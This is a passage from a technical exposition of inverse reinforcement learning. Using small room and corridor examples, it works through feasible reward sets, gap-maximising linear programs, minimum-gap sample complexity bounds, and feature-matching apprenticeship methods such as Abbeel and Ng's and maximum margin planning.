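These conditions are equivalent to the penalties being non-negative. With the expert's values V(L) = r(L, move) + r(R, stay) and V(R) = 2r(R, stay), the penalty for staying in L is half the difference between the two sides of the first inequality, and the penalty for leaving R is half the difference between the two sides of the second. The triangle lies in a four-dimensional space, and the degenerate rewards are the directions perpendicular to it, along which all its corners are equally far out.

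Linear-programming duality explains why the two descriptions agree. According to *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, the expert is optimal under r exactly when there are numbers v(s) that satisfy two conditions. First, v(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ r(s, a) for every state and action. Second, the average of v over the starting states equals the expert's return. Writing ζ(s, a) for the slack in each inequality recovers the explicit formula. The sum of the slacks, weighted by the expert's visit frequencies, equals the average of v over the starting states minus the expert's return. The second condition makes this sum zero, so the slack is zero on every pair the expert visits.

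This version is useful in practice because a linear-programming solver can search the whole set, and a researcher can add further information, such as a person's preference between two trajectories, as another linear constraint.

### States the expert never reaches

The explicit formula requires zero penalty on every action in the expert's policy, while the normal cone requires it only for actions in states the expert reaches. If the expert reaches every state from the starting distribution, the two sets are identical. Otherwise the normal cone is larger, because it requires the expert's return to be optimal only from the starting distribution.

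Suppose the agent starts in R. The expert stays there and never sees L. Consider a reward of 1 for staying in R, 0.9 for staying in L and 0 for moving. The expert's return is 2. Staying in L forever is worth 1.8, so an agent that left R for L and stayed there would get 0 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, and the expert is optimal from the start. But in L, the expert's action is to move, which is worth only 1, less than the 1.8 from staying. The reward is therefore feasible if the expert has to be optimal only from its starting point, but not if it has to be optimal everywhere. If rewards depend only on the room, both definitions give the same feasible set here, the half-plane R(R) ≥ R(L).

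Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, argue for the weaker requirement. They reason that the expert's behavior in unreachable states can't be learned from recordings, and doesn't matter if the aim is to train a policy that does well from the same starting distribution. They also prove that every reward that meets the stricter requirement meets the weaker one.

The weaker definition complicates the test of one-step changes. If the reward for staying in L rises to 5 in the last example, leaving R once and then following the expert, who would come straight back, is worth only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. That looks worse than the expert's 2, but leaving R and then staying in L is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Lazzati and colleagues therefore require the expert's actions to pass the test against every policy that agrees with the expert in the states the expert reaches, whatever that policy does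 in the others.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, again define feasibility by the return from the start, and note that earlier definitions were more restrictive. The restriction is worth keeping when the learner can query the expert in any state, as Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues assume. An agent trained on the reward of 0.9 for staying in L would match the expert from R, but would stay in L if placed there. The stricter definition rules that reward out, but it requires knowing what the expert would do in L.

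### Bounded rewards

Authors also differ on how large a reward may be. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues define the feasible set over all real-valued rewards, as does *Offline Inverse RL*. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli restrict every reward to the range from −1 to 1, as does *A Unified Linear Programming Framework*, while Lindner and colleagues use a range from 0 to a fixed maximum. Kim and colleagues use the normalisation from the previous section, which requires rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1.

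Bounding the rewards reduces the cone to a bounded set. For state-only rewards between −1 and 1, the half-plane becomes a triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), where the first number is the reward in L. The bounded set is still convex, so the average of two feasible rewards is feasible, but their sum may fall outside the bounds.

Bounding the rewards loses little of substance, because every feasible reward can be scaled down to lie between −1 and 1 and remain feasible. For example, multiplying the rewards 0, 0.5, 2 and 2.5 from the end of the previous section by 0.4 gives 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If rewards must also be non-negative, we can add a constant before scaling.

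Bounds on rewards also imply bounds on values and penalties, and the theory of estimation uses these bounds later. With H steps and rewards between −1 and 1, the value at step h lies between −(H − h + 1) and H − h + 1, because H − h + 1 rewards remain. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli give H − h + 1 as the limit for the penalties too, but this is half the correct limit when rewards can be negative. In a one-step problem with a reward of 1 for the expert's action and −1 for the alternative, the penalty is 2, while their limit is 1.

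A learner that selects a single reward by making the penalties as large as possible must limit the reward's size. Without a limit, doubling any reward with positive penalties doubles all of its penalties, so there is no maximum.

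## Choosing a reward by the gap between actions

Feasible rewards differ in how much return an agent loses by departing from the expert's policy, from almost none to a great deal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell suggested, as a natural heuristic, picking a reward that differentiates the expert's policy from other policies as much as possible. This leads to a linear program that can be solved efficiently.

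### The linear program

The program is for a deterministic expert and a reward that depends only on the state. Write F_a for the matrix (P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹ from the optimality inequalities, and F_a(s) for its row for state s. The product F_a(s)R is then the expected value of the next state under the expert's action, minus its expected value under action a. The program is to maximise

Σ_s min_a F_a(s)R − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

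subject to F_a(s)R ≥ 0 for every s and a, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every s. In each state, a ranges over the actions that the expert does not take.

The minimum over a compares the expert's action with the best alternative, which has the smallest difference in value. The first sum adds up these differences over all states. Each term is the action gap divided by γ, so in the two rooms it is twice the action gap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) instead add up the differences between the expert's action and every alternative. A reward could then score well by making a few actions very bad, even if another action ties with the expert's.

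The inequalities F_a(s)R ≥ 0 keep the expert optimal. Without them, a large gap in one state could make up for a negative gap in another. Any such maximisation also needs a limit on the reward's size, which the bound R_max provides.

The last term penalises the L1 norm of the reward, the sum of its absolute values, to favour simple rewards that are zero in most states. This penalty grows by λ per unit of reward, even near zero. If a unit of reward in some state adds less than λ to the gaps, the best reward for that state is usually exactly zero. A penalty on squared rewards would grow very slowly near zero, so it would shrink rewards without making them exactly zero.

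Because the minimum is not linear, the program can replace it with an extra variable t(s) for each state, maximise the sum of the t(s), and require t(s) ≤ F_a(s)R for every a. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, use an equivalent device to write the whole program in a few dozen lines of Python. They recommend this approach for psychology and neuroscience, where later experiments may depend on the inferred reward. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum, which can happen with most later IRL methods.

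In the two rooms, the row for "stay" in L and the row for "move" in R are both (−1, 1). With R_max = 1, the objective is therefore

2(R(R) − R(L)) − λ(|R(L)| + |R(R)|).

Raising R(R) above zero adds 2 per unit to the gap term and λ per unit to the simplicity penalty, and so does lowering R(L) below zero. If λ is less than 2, both rewards go to their limits, so (R(L), R(R)) = (−1, 1). If λ is more than 2, any non-zero reward adds more to the penalty than to the gap term, so the answer is (0, 0), the degenerate solution that the gap was supposed to exclude. If λ is exactly 2, zero ties with every reward for which R(L) ≤ 0 ≤ R(R).

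The program never has (0, 1) as its unique solution, although this reward is simpler than (−1, 1) and explains the expert's behavior just as well. If rewards also had to be non-negative, (0, 1) would be the unique solution for any λ below 2. Zhu and colleagues suggest this restriction when prior information supports it.

### Setting the penalty

The two rooms are too symmetrical to show the penalty working as intended, so this example uses a corridor of three rooms, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. The actions are "left" and "right", and walking into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The expert always goes right, and γ is again 0.5. The table gives the rows of F for "left", which are the extra discounted visits to each room that result from choosing "right" instead of "left" at the current step.

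| Current room | Extra visits to 1 | Extra visits to 2 | Extra visits to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | −2 | −1 | 3 |

There is only one alternative action, so the summed gap is −2R(1) − R(2) + 3R(3). A unit of positive reward in room 3 adds 3 to the gap, and a unit of negative reward adds 2 in room 1 and 1 in room 2. As λ rises, the rewards drop to zero one room at a time, starting with the room that adds least. With R_max = 1, the solutions are:

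| λ | R(1) | R(2) | R(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most people would guess the third reward, which is 1 at the expert's destination and 0 elsewhere. In Ng and Russell's own results, the estimated reward also becomes simpler as the penalty rises, as shown in plots from their paper that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces.

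Zhu and colleagues prove that zero is an optimal solution once λ reaches a critical value, which they calculate from the slope of the summed gap at R = 0. With two actions, the critical value is the largest column total in absolute value, which is 2 in the two rooms and 3 in the corridor. With more actions, the summed gap can have a kink at zero and so a range of slopes, and the critical value comes from the slope whose largest entry is smallest. The calculation leaves out the optimality inequalities, which may exclude the rewards that would otherwise score better than zero, so in some problems zero becomes optimal at a smaller λ than the formula gives.

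Zhu and colleagues recommend finding λ by bisection. The user supplies a lower and an upper limit, and the algorithm solves the program with λ halfway between them. If the best score is zero, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit; otherwise it becomes the new lower limit. The search stops when the limits are close together and the last reward was not zero. In the corridor, the search ends with λ just below 3 and returns a reward of 1 in room 3 alone.

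This procedure is meant to find the sparsest reward that still carries some information about the expert. Sparsity is a reasonable assumption for an agent with one destination, but a poor one for a driver who weighs speed, distance and comfort everywhere on the road. R_max matters much less because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, it changes the size of the non-zero rewards but not which ones are non-zero, so users can set it to any positive number.

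### Large state spaces and recorded trajectories

A table of rewards is impractical when there are very many states, and impossible when the state is a continuous quantity such as position. For these problems, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's average speed, the learner only has to find the weights. Values are linear in the reward, so a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its values under each feature, and the problem is still a linear program.

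An infinite state space has infinitely many optimality inequalities, so the learner checks a sample of states. The features may also allow no weights for which the expert is optimal, other than those that make the reward zero or constant. Ng and Russell therefore replaced the inequality constraints with a penalty. A positive gap x counts as x in the objective and a negative gap counts as 2x, so a violation lowers the objective by twice as much as a positive gap of the same size raises it. A limit on the size of the weights replaces R_max.

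Suppose that in the corridor the only feature marks the middle room, so the reward is w in room 2 and 0 elsewhere, with w between −1 and 1. A positive w makes the expert's action worse in rooms 2 and 3, and a negative w makes it worse in room 1. Under the strict inequalities, w = 0 is the only solution. With w = −1, the three gaps are −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The negative gap counts double, so the score is −1 + 0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which is higher than the score of 0 at w = 0. The penalty has avoided the degenerate answer, but an agent that maximises the new reward will stay in room 1 if it starts there, which the expert would never do. The result also depends on the factor of 2, since any factor above 3 makes w = 0 the best answer again.

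Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from recorded trajectories. The Gradient describes its steps:

1. Estimate the expert's value from the starting state, as a function of the weights, by averaging over the recordings. Do the same for a randomly chosen policy by running it.
2. Solve a linear program for the weights that put the expert's value as far as possible above that of every other policy found so far.
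3. Compute an optimal policy for the resulting reward, add it to the list, and return to step 2. Stop after a large number of rounds.

In the two rooms, suppose the agent starts in L and the random policy stays there. The expert makes one discounted visit to each room, while the random policy makes two to L and none to R. The difference in value is R(R) − R(L), so with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the linear program assigns −1 to L and 1 to R. The optimal policy for that reward is the expert's own, so there is no difference in value left to maximize. This algorithm compares the total values of whole policies rather than single actions, an approach that Abbeel and Ng developed further. The Brown slides call it an important first step but not very practical or efficient. Each round requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem, and the learner needs a simulator or the real environment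 to run its policies.

### Experiments

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on small problems with finite or continuous state spaces. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5 replicated three of these tests and described their design.

The first test is a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left corner and heads for the upper-right corner, where it stays permanently. It can move in four directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Shaz-5 used the dynamics and a trained agent's policy to recover a reward that closely approximated the true one.

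The second test is the "mountain car", a standard problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives. Shaz-5 modelled the reward as a function of position alone, built from 26 bell-shaped curves, and the result captured the structure of the true reward.

The third test is a continuous version of the grid. The agent moves 0.2 at a time, with added noise, in a unit square, and the reward is 1 in a small square at the upper right. Shaz-5 calls the trajectory algorithm's solutions reasonable. These are verbal judgements about easy problems. Most of the problems have a single goal, and a sparsity penalty favours that kind of reward.

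Zhu and colleagues report a larger test on a 16 × 16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. They gave the program the optimal policy in every state. With λ = 2 and R_max = 100, the program took 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 means they are proportional and a random reward would score about 0. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94% of states.

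The incomplete match is odd because the inequalities force the expert's policy to be optimal under any reward that the program returns. In the remaining 15 or so states, other actions probably tied with the expert's, either exactly or to within the solver's numerical error. Ng and Russell's objective allows such ties because it adds up the gaps, so large gaps in some states can compensate for ties in others.

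In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues studied an agent that pursues a reward in a 48 × 48 grid. Whenever the agent collects the reward, a new one appears elsewhere. Over the whole recording, the agent takes conflicting actions in the same places, so the original program is likely to return the zero reward. The researchers instead split the recording of 2,022 actions into 48 segments, one per reward location, and required the agent's actions to be optimal only in the states it visited in each segment. The highest estimated reward was in the right place in every segment, and the estimated rewards predicted 94% of the agent's actions. However, the researchers gave the program the times when the reward moved, and a scientist observing a real animal would have to infer them.

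### Requiring a minimum gap

Komanduru and Honorio objected that Ng and Russell's program has no guarantee when the learner estimates the dynamics from data. A reward can make the expert optimal under the estimated transition probabilities but not under the true ones, especially if it leaves ties. Their remedy is to require a gap in every state. They call a problem β-strictly separable if some reward R* has an L1 norm of 1 and satisfies

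F_a(s)R* ≥ β > 0 for every state s and every action a that the expert does not take there.

The largest possible β measures how clearly a reward of fixed size can separate the expert's actions from the rest. It is 1 in the two rooms and 2/3 in the corridor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) extends the definition to continuous states and notes that every problem with a strictly optimal solution is separable for some β. The separability assumption is therefore weak unless β has to be large.

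Komanduru and Honorio's program minimises the L1 norm of the reward subject to F_a(s)R ≥ 1 for every state and alternative action. The number 1 only sets the scale. The program can't return the zero reward, which fails every inequality, and there is no λ to choose. In the corridor, it returns (−0.5, 0, 1), which is not the unique solution of Ng and Russell's program with R_max = 1 for any λ. In the two rooms, every reward from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) whose entries differ by exactly 1 has the same norm, so the program doesn't determine a unique reward.

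The minimum gap protects against errors in the estimated dynamics. If every entry of the estimated F is within ε of its true value, each estimated gap of a reward R differs from the true gap by at most ε times the L1 norm of R. R* can be scaled to have estimated gaps of at least 1 and a norm of 1/(β − ε), so the program's answer, which has the smallest norm, can't have a larger one. Its true gaps are therefore at least 1 − ε/(β − ε). If ε is at most half the separation β, this bound is not negative, and the expert is optimal under the true dynamics. The learner generally has to know the transition probabilities more precisely than that, because Komanduru and Honorio show that errors in them can grow by a factor of up to 2((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)² in F, where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

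From this, they derive a sufficient number of samples for success with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ (64 / αβ²) × ((d − 1)γ + 1)² / (1 − γ)⁴ × log(4nk/δ).

Here n is the number of states and k is the number of actions. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from the start in one step with probability at least α. The paper summarises the bound as order d² log(nk)/β². That summary leaves out α, which cannot exceed 1/n because the probabilities of reaching the n states sum to at most 1. The full bound therefore contains at least one more factor of n.

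In practice, nobody knows β in advance, so Komanduru and Honorio suggest checking the norm of the solution afterwards. If the norm is well below 1/ε, where ε is now the likely error for the given number of samples, then with high probability the reward makes the expert optimal under the true dynamics.

The experiments used 30 random problems with five states and five actions, and 30 with seven of each, all with a discount factor of 0.1. They included only separable problems, with β around 0.0032, and estimated the dynamics from trajectories of random actions. A trial succeeded if the expert was optimal under the recovered reward and the true dynamics. The new program's success rate reached almost 100% shortly after the number of samples passed the bound. Ng and Russell's program did far worse, as did three other methods on the larger problems. These results are good evidence that ties cause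 trouble when the dynamics are uncertain. They are less clear as a ranking of the methods, because some of the others aim to match the expert's value rather than its exact policy.

### How many samples are unavoidable

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the minimum number of samples any method needs. They constructed a family of problems with two actions. The expert's action leads to all n states with equal probability, and the other action has slightly different probabilities in each problem. Each problem has a reward that makes the expert optimal in that problem and no other. To find a correct reward, the learner must therefore identify which problem produced the data, but the problems differ so little that short trajectories from them look almost the same. Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone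 can identify a source from noisy data, then gives a number of samples below which every method fails at least half the time.

The paper's main lower bound is of order n log n, but this holds only if β shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/2) as the number of states n grows. If β varies independently of n, within the range the construction allows, the bound is of order log n/(n²β²). Both this and the upper bound grow as 1/β², so halving the separation β quadruples the amount of data in each bound. The two bounds differ in how they depend on the number of states, by a factor of roughly n⁴ when d = n, even ignoring α.

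For seven states, seven actions and β = 0.0032, the order expression for the upper bound gives about 19 million samples, while the formula for the lower bound gives about 370. In simulations, every method tested succeeded less than half the time when the sample size was near or below the lower bound, and improved only well above it. The true requirement could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

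### Whether the true reward has a large gap

These guarantees apply to recovering a reward that makes the expert optimal. In their experiments, Komanduru and Honorio fixed the expert's policy and checked whether the recovered reward made it optimal, so they had no true reward to compare it with. A large gap makes a reward informative and robust to small errors, which is useful when the goal is to reproduce the expert's policy, but these advantages are not evidence that the expert's own reward has a large gap.

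In the corridor, for example, the true reward might be (0, 0.9, 1), if the expert likes room 2 nearly as much as room 3, or (0, −0.5, 1), if the expert dislikes room 2 and passes through it only to reach room 3. The expert goes right in every room under either reward. If room 3 closed, the first expert would settle in room 2 and the second in room 1. For λ between 1 and 2, Ng and Russell's program gives the reward (−1, 0, 1), which would send an agent to room 2. For λ below 1 or between 2 and 3, it gives a reward that would leave the agent indifferent between rooms 1 and 2. The agent's behavior after the closure therefore depends on λ, which has nothing to do with what the expert wants.

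The problem is worse if rewards may depend on actions, an extension that Zhu and colleagues describe as easy. In the two rooms, with rewards between −1 and 1, the sum of the two action gaps is

2r(R, stay) − r(L, stay) − r(R, move).

With a small penalty, the best reward is 1 for staying in R, 0 for moving in L and −1 for the two actions the expert avoids. This is close to the imitation reward from earlier, and it fails in the same way if staying and moving swap effects. The simplest way to make other actions worse than the expert's is to penalise them directly, so maximising the gap pushes action-dependent rewards towards imitation. A reward that depends only on the state can't penalise actions directly, so the restriction to such rewards is more important to Ng and Russell's method than it may seem.

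A minimum gap can exclude the true reward. In the 5 × 5 grid, the true reward singles out the upper-right corner, and the grid is symmetrical about the diagonal that leads there, so "up" and "right" are equally good in the other four squares on that diagonal. The expert has to choose one of them in each square, but Komanduru and Honorio's program allows only rewards that make the chosen direction strictly better. In the corner itself, every action has the same effect, so no reward on states can create a gap, and the program has no solution if it includes that state's inequalities.

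Komanduru and Honorio acknowledge that their method doesn't cover ties. If every non-zero feasible reward leaves a tie somewhere, as with an expert that moves in both rooms, even a tiny error in the estimated dynamics can turn the tie into a preference in either direction. They conclude that such problems would need infinitely many samples. The same sensitivity affects estimates of a reward set defined by a minimum gap.

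## Choosing a reward by the gap between policies

A learner that compares single actions has to know what the expert would do in every state, which recordings seldom show. Recordings do give a fair estimate of how well the expert does overall. Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm used this estimate to look for a reward under which the expert's total return exceeds that of other policies. Abbeel and Ng developed the idea into an algorithm with a guarantee on the learner's performance, but not on the reward it finds.

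### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. A policy's value from the start is then

w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature. If one feature is 1 whenever a car is in the right lane, its expectation is the average discounted time the car spends there. With one indicator feature per state, the feature expectations are the average discounted visits to each state, which equal the occupancy measure summed over actions.

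If the agent starts in L, the expert's feature expectations in the two rooms are (1, 1), where the first number is for visits to L. An agent that always stays has (2, 0), and one that moves at every step has (4/3, 2/3).

The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over recordings. It can also average two policies by tossing a fair coin at the start to choose one and following that policy throughout, which gives feature expectations halfway between those of the two policies. The achievable vectors therefore fill a polytope, as occupancy measures do.

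### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

The algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of Euclidean length at most 1, that maximise the margin t, which is the smallest value of w·(μ_E − μ(π)) over the policies π on the list.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s), add it to the list, and return to step 2.

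The limit on the length of w makes step 2 a quadratic program. A support vector machine solves the same problem when finding the widest gap between two groups of points, here with the expert alone in one group. The value t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of the policies found so far, and w points from that mixture to μ_E.

In the two rooms, the first round goes much as it did for Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm. If the first policy is to stay in L, the difference μ_E − μ(π) is (−1, 1), so the best weights are (−0.71, 0.71), with a margin of about 1.41, and their optimal policy is the expert's. Once that policy is added to the list, no weights give a positive margin, so the algorithm stops. In this last round, every w of length at most 1 with w_R ≥ w_L, including w = 0, achieves the maximum margin of zero. These are all the feasible rewards within the length limit, so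 the algorithm finds the right policy but gives no basis for choosing among the feasible rewards.

### Why matching is enough for performance

A policy's value under the true weights w* differs from the expert's by w*·(μ(π) − μ_E), where μ(π) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the policy and the expert. If these vectors are within ε of each other and w* has length at most 1, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the values differ by at most ε. The same bound holds for any weights of that length, so the learner can nearly match the expert's value without knowing which reward is the true one.

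When the algorithm stops, for every permitted reward, at least one policy on the list performs within ε of the expert. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the algorithm can mix them to get within ε of μ_E. The mixture needs at most k + 1 policies. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in approximating it by such a sum.

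Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)),

and that, for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

expert trajectories. Neither expression contains the number of states. With 64 features, 95% confidence and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, the second formula gives about 100,000 trajectories, although far fewer sufficed in their experiments.

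They also give a simpler version that needs no quadratic program. It keeps one mixture of policies and sets w to the difference between μ_E and the mixture's feature expectations. It then moves the mixture towards each new policy, stopping at the point closest to μ_E. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019), Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues identified this as an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a convex optimisation method from 1956. When k and γ are fixed, a variant that can also remove weight from unhelpful policies needs only O(log(1/ε)) rounds. Zahavy and colleagues observe that methods for finding the weights had not achieved this speed, partly because the weights have no unique solution. The search for a policy, by contrast, has a single target in feature space.

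### A match without an explanation

The algorithm can match an expert without finding a reward that explains the expert's behaviour, as happens with an expert that moves at every step. If rewards depend only on the room, only constant rewards explain this expert, as an earlier section showed. Starting again from the policy of staying in L, the algorithm first finds weights that favour R and adds the policy of going to R and staying there. The expert's vector (4/3, 2/3) is a mixture of one third of (2, 0) and two thirds of (1, 1), so the algorithm stops. The resulting agent stays in L forever with probability 1/3 and otherwise goes to R and stays there. It earns exactly as much as the expert under every reward on rooms, but it never goes back and forth.

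Even when an informative reward exists, the reward the algorithm finds can depend on an incidental detail. In the three-room corridor from the previous section, an agent that starts in room 1 has four distinct courses of action. The last column of the table is used later.

| Policy | Visits to rooms 1, 2, 3 | Discounted "left" moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always right (expert) | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Always left | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
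| Back and forth between 1 and 2 | 4/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3 |
| Right to room 3, then back and forth between 3 and 2 | 1, 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the first policy is "always left", the first weights are proportional to (−2, 1, 1). Rooms 2 and 3 are equally good under this reward, so the expert's policy ties with the last one in the table. If the planner returns the expert's policy, the algorithm stops. If it returns the other policy, the next weights are proportional to (−1, −4, 5), and the planner then finds the expert's policy. Both runs imitate the expert perfectly, but room 2 ties for best under the first run's final reward and is the worst room under the second's.

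### Experiments with feature matching

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on 128 × 128 grids, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. About a tenth of the regions had a reward. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance with far fewer recordings than three simpler methods, one of which copied the expert's action in states that appeared in the recordings and acted at random elsewhere. The algorithm needed even fewer recordings when the researchers specified which regions had rewards.

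Their better-known experiment used a simulated highway, where the car travels faster than the other traffic and can change lanes or drive off the road. One of the researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds per style and picked a policy by inspection. The learned driving resembled the demonstration in every case. The table gives the discounted share of time in collision and the weight on collisions.

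| Style | Demonstrator | Learned policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Off-road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

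Abbeel and Ng note that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although their theory doesn't guarantee this. The last two drivers collided equally often, yet the weight on collisions is close to zero only for the driver who ignored other cars. Other weights are harder to defend. The middle-lane driver never used the left or right lane, so the demonstration contains no evidence about which is worse, but the weights are −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right.

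Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that matching also reproduces an expert's faults, so the apprentice does almost as well as the expert but not much better. Their alternative is a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make that policy look worst relative to the expert. The designer restricts the opponent by stating in advance whether each feature is good or bad. For example, if we know that time in R is good and nothing else matters, the learner can beat the expert that moves at every step by going to R and staying there. The number of rounds also grows with log k instead of k log k.

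In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one expert drove slowly and tried to crash, with 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this rate exactly, while the game method drove at medium speed with no collisions. The game method's advantage comes from the designer knowing the sign of each feature. If the designer doesn't know the signs and includes each feature along with its negative, the game method also imitates the expert.

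### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a robot to learn from paths that a person had drawn on one map and then plan its own paths on others. Features such as vegetation and slope describe each place, and one set of weights has to work on every map. For a single demonstration, their program is to minimise

½‖w‖² + Cζ

subject to w·μ_E + ζ ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π.

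The loss L(π) measures how much a policy differs from the demonstration, so a very different policy must score much worse than the expert, while a similar one may score almost as well. Because demonstrators make mistakes and features are incomplete, the slack ζ allows the expert to fall short of the required margin, with a penalty of C per unit. This program minimises the size of the weights for fixed margins, whereas Abbeel and Ng maximise the margin for weights of a fixed size.

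Under zero weights, every policy scores zero, so the constraints require the slack ζ to be at least the largest loss of any policy. If some policy has a positive loss, the zero reward is therefore infeasible without slack, and allowing slack gives it a penalty of C times the largest loss.

In the two rooms, let the loss be the discounted number of times that the agent chooses a different action from the expert. Staying in L then has a loss of 2, and moving at every step has a loss of 2/3. The expert's value exceeds the values of these policies by w_R − w_L and (w_R − w_L)/3 respectively, so both constraints require w_R − w_L ≥ 2. The smallest weights (w_L, w_R) that satisfy them are (−1, 1). If C is less than 1, allowing some slack gives a lower objective than keeping the full margin, and the solution shrinks to (−C, C). It reaches zero only if C = 0, when slack has no penalty.

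Whether the program returns the zero reward depends on the loss. For path planning, Ratliff and colleagues suggest a loss that counts the states the planner visits but the teacher did not. In the two-room example, the expert visits both rooms, so this loss would be zero for every policy and the program would return the zero reward. Ratliff and colleagues intended this loss for routes without loops, and for more general problems they suggest penalising actions that differ from the teacher's.

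Slack can also allow a reward that fails to explain the expert. For the expert that moves at every step, the same action-based loss with any C of at least 0.75 gives the weights (−0.5, 0.5) and a slack of 4/3. An agent with this reward goes to R and stays there, so the reward is not feasible, although it is not degenerate.

To solve the program on large maps, Ratliff and colleagues repeatedly call an ordinary route planner. In each round, they add the loss to the current reward, which gives paths a bonus for departing from the demonstration, and compute the best path. They then shift the weights towards the demonstration's features and away from those of the planner's path, and shrink the weights slightly. If the demonstration scores at least as high as the planner's path even with the bonus, it should compare better still once the bonus is removed.

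In one experiment, the program learned from a single path drawn on a satellite image. When that path followed a road, the program planned routes along roads in a different region, and when it kept to the trees, the program planned routes under cover. A second experiment used laser measurements from a helicopter. On new terrain, the learned paths often matched the teacher's, and when they didn't, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

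Ratliff and colleagues compared this method with a classifier that predicted the teacher's next step. The classifier was right 70 to 85% of the time but produced poor paths, presumably because a route needs many correct steps in a row. They also had a trainer label regions as low, medium or high cost. The resulting cost maps looked right, but the planner did significantly worse with them. These comparisons are good evidence that the learned weights are useful for planning on similar terrain, though much of the evidence consists of example images. The later project page, *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)* by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, adds that a linear reward can fail on simple image features and describes non-linear versions that do better.

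### How features and losses affect the answer

The limit on the length of w treats all features alike, so the result depends on the features' units. Suppose that in the two-room example, the feature for R is 0.1 instead of 1 when the agent is there. The vectors become (1, 0.1) for the expert and (2, 0) for staying, and Abbeel and Ng's weights become about (−0.995, 0.0995). Multiplying by the features gives rewards of −0.995 in L and 0.00995 in R. The expert is optimal under both the original and new rewards, but the penalty in L was originally the same size as the reward in R and is now 100 times larger.

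Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that the units of the features also affect the performance guarantee. Suppose a policy matches the expert on one feature and falls short by ε on another. If the true reward depends heavily enough on the second feature, the policy can do far worse than the expert even though its feature expectations are close. Abbeel and Ng's theorem still holds because it assumes the true weights are small, so the designer has to choose units that make them small.

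In Neu and Szepesvári's grid experiments, the error of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method rose from 0.047 to 0.070 when the features were transformed linearly, and to 0.247 when noise was added. The first increase is small next to the standard deviation of 0.148 with the original features. The best version of Neu and Szepesvári's method, which adjusts the reward until the resulting policy matches the expert's actions, had errors of at most 0.016. The error measured disagreement with the expert's actions, which only their method is designed to minimize.

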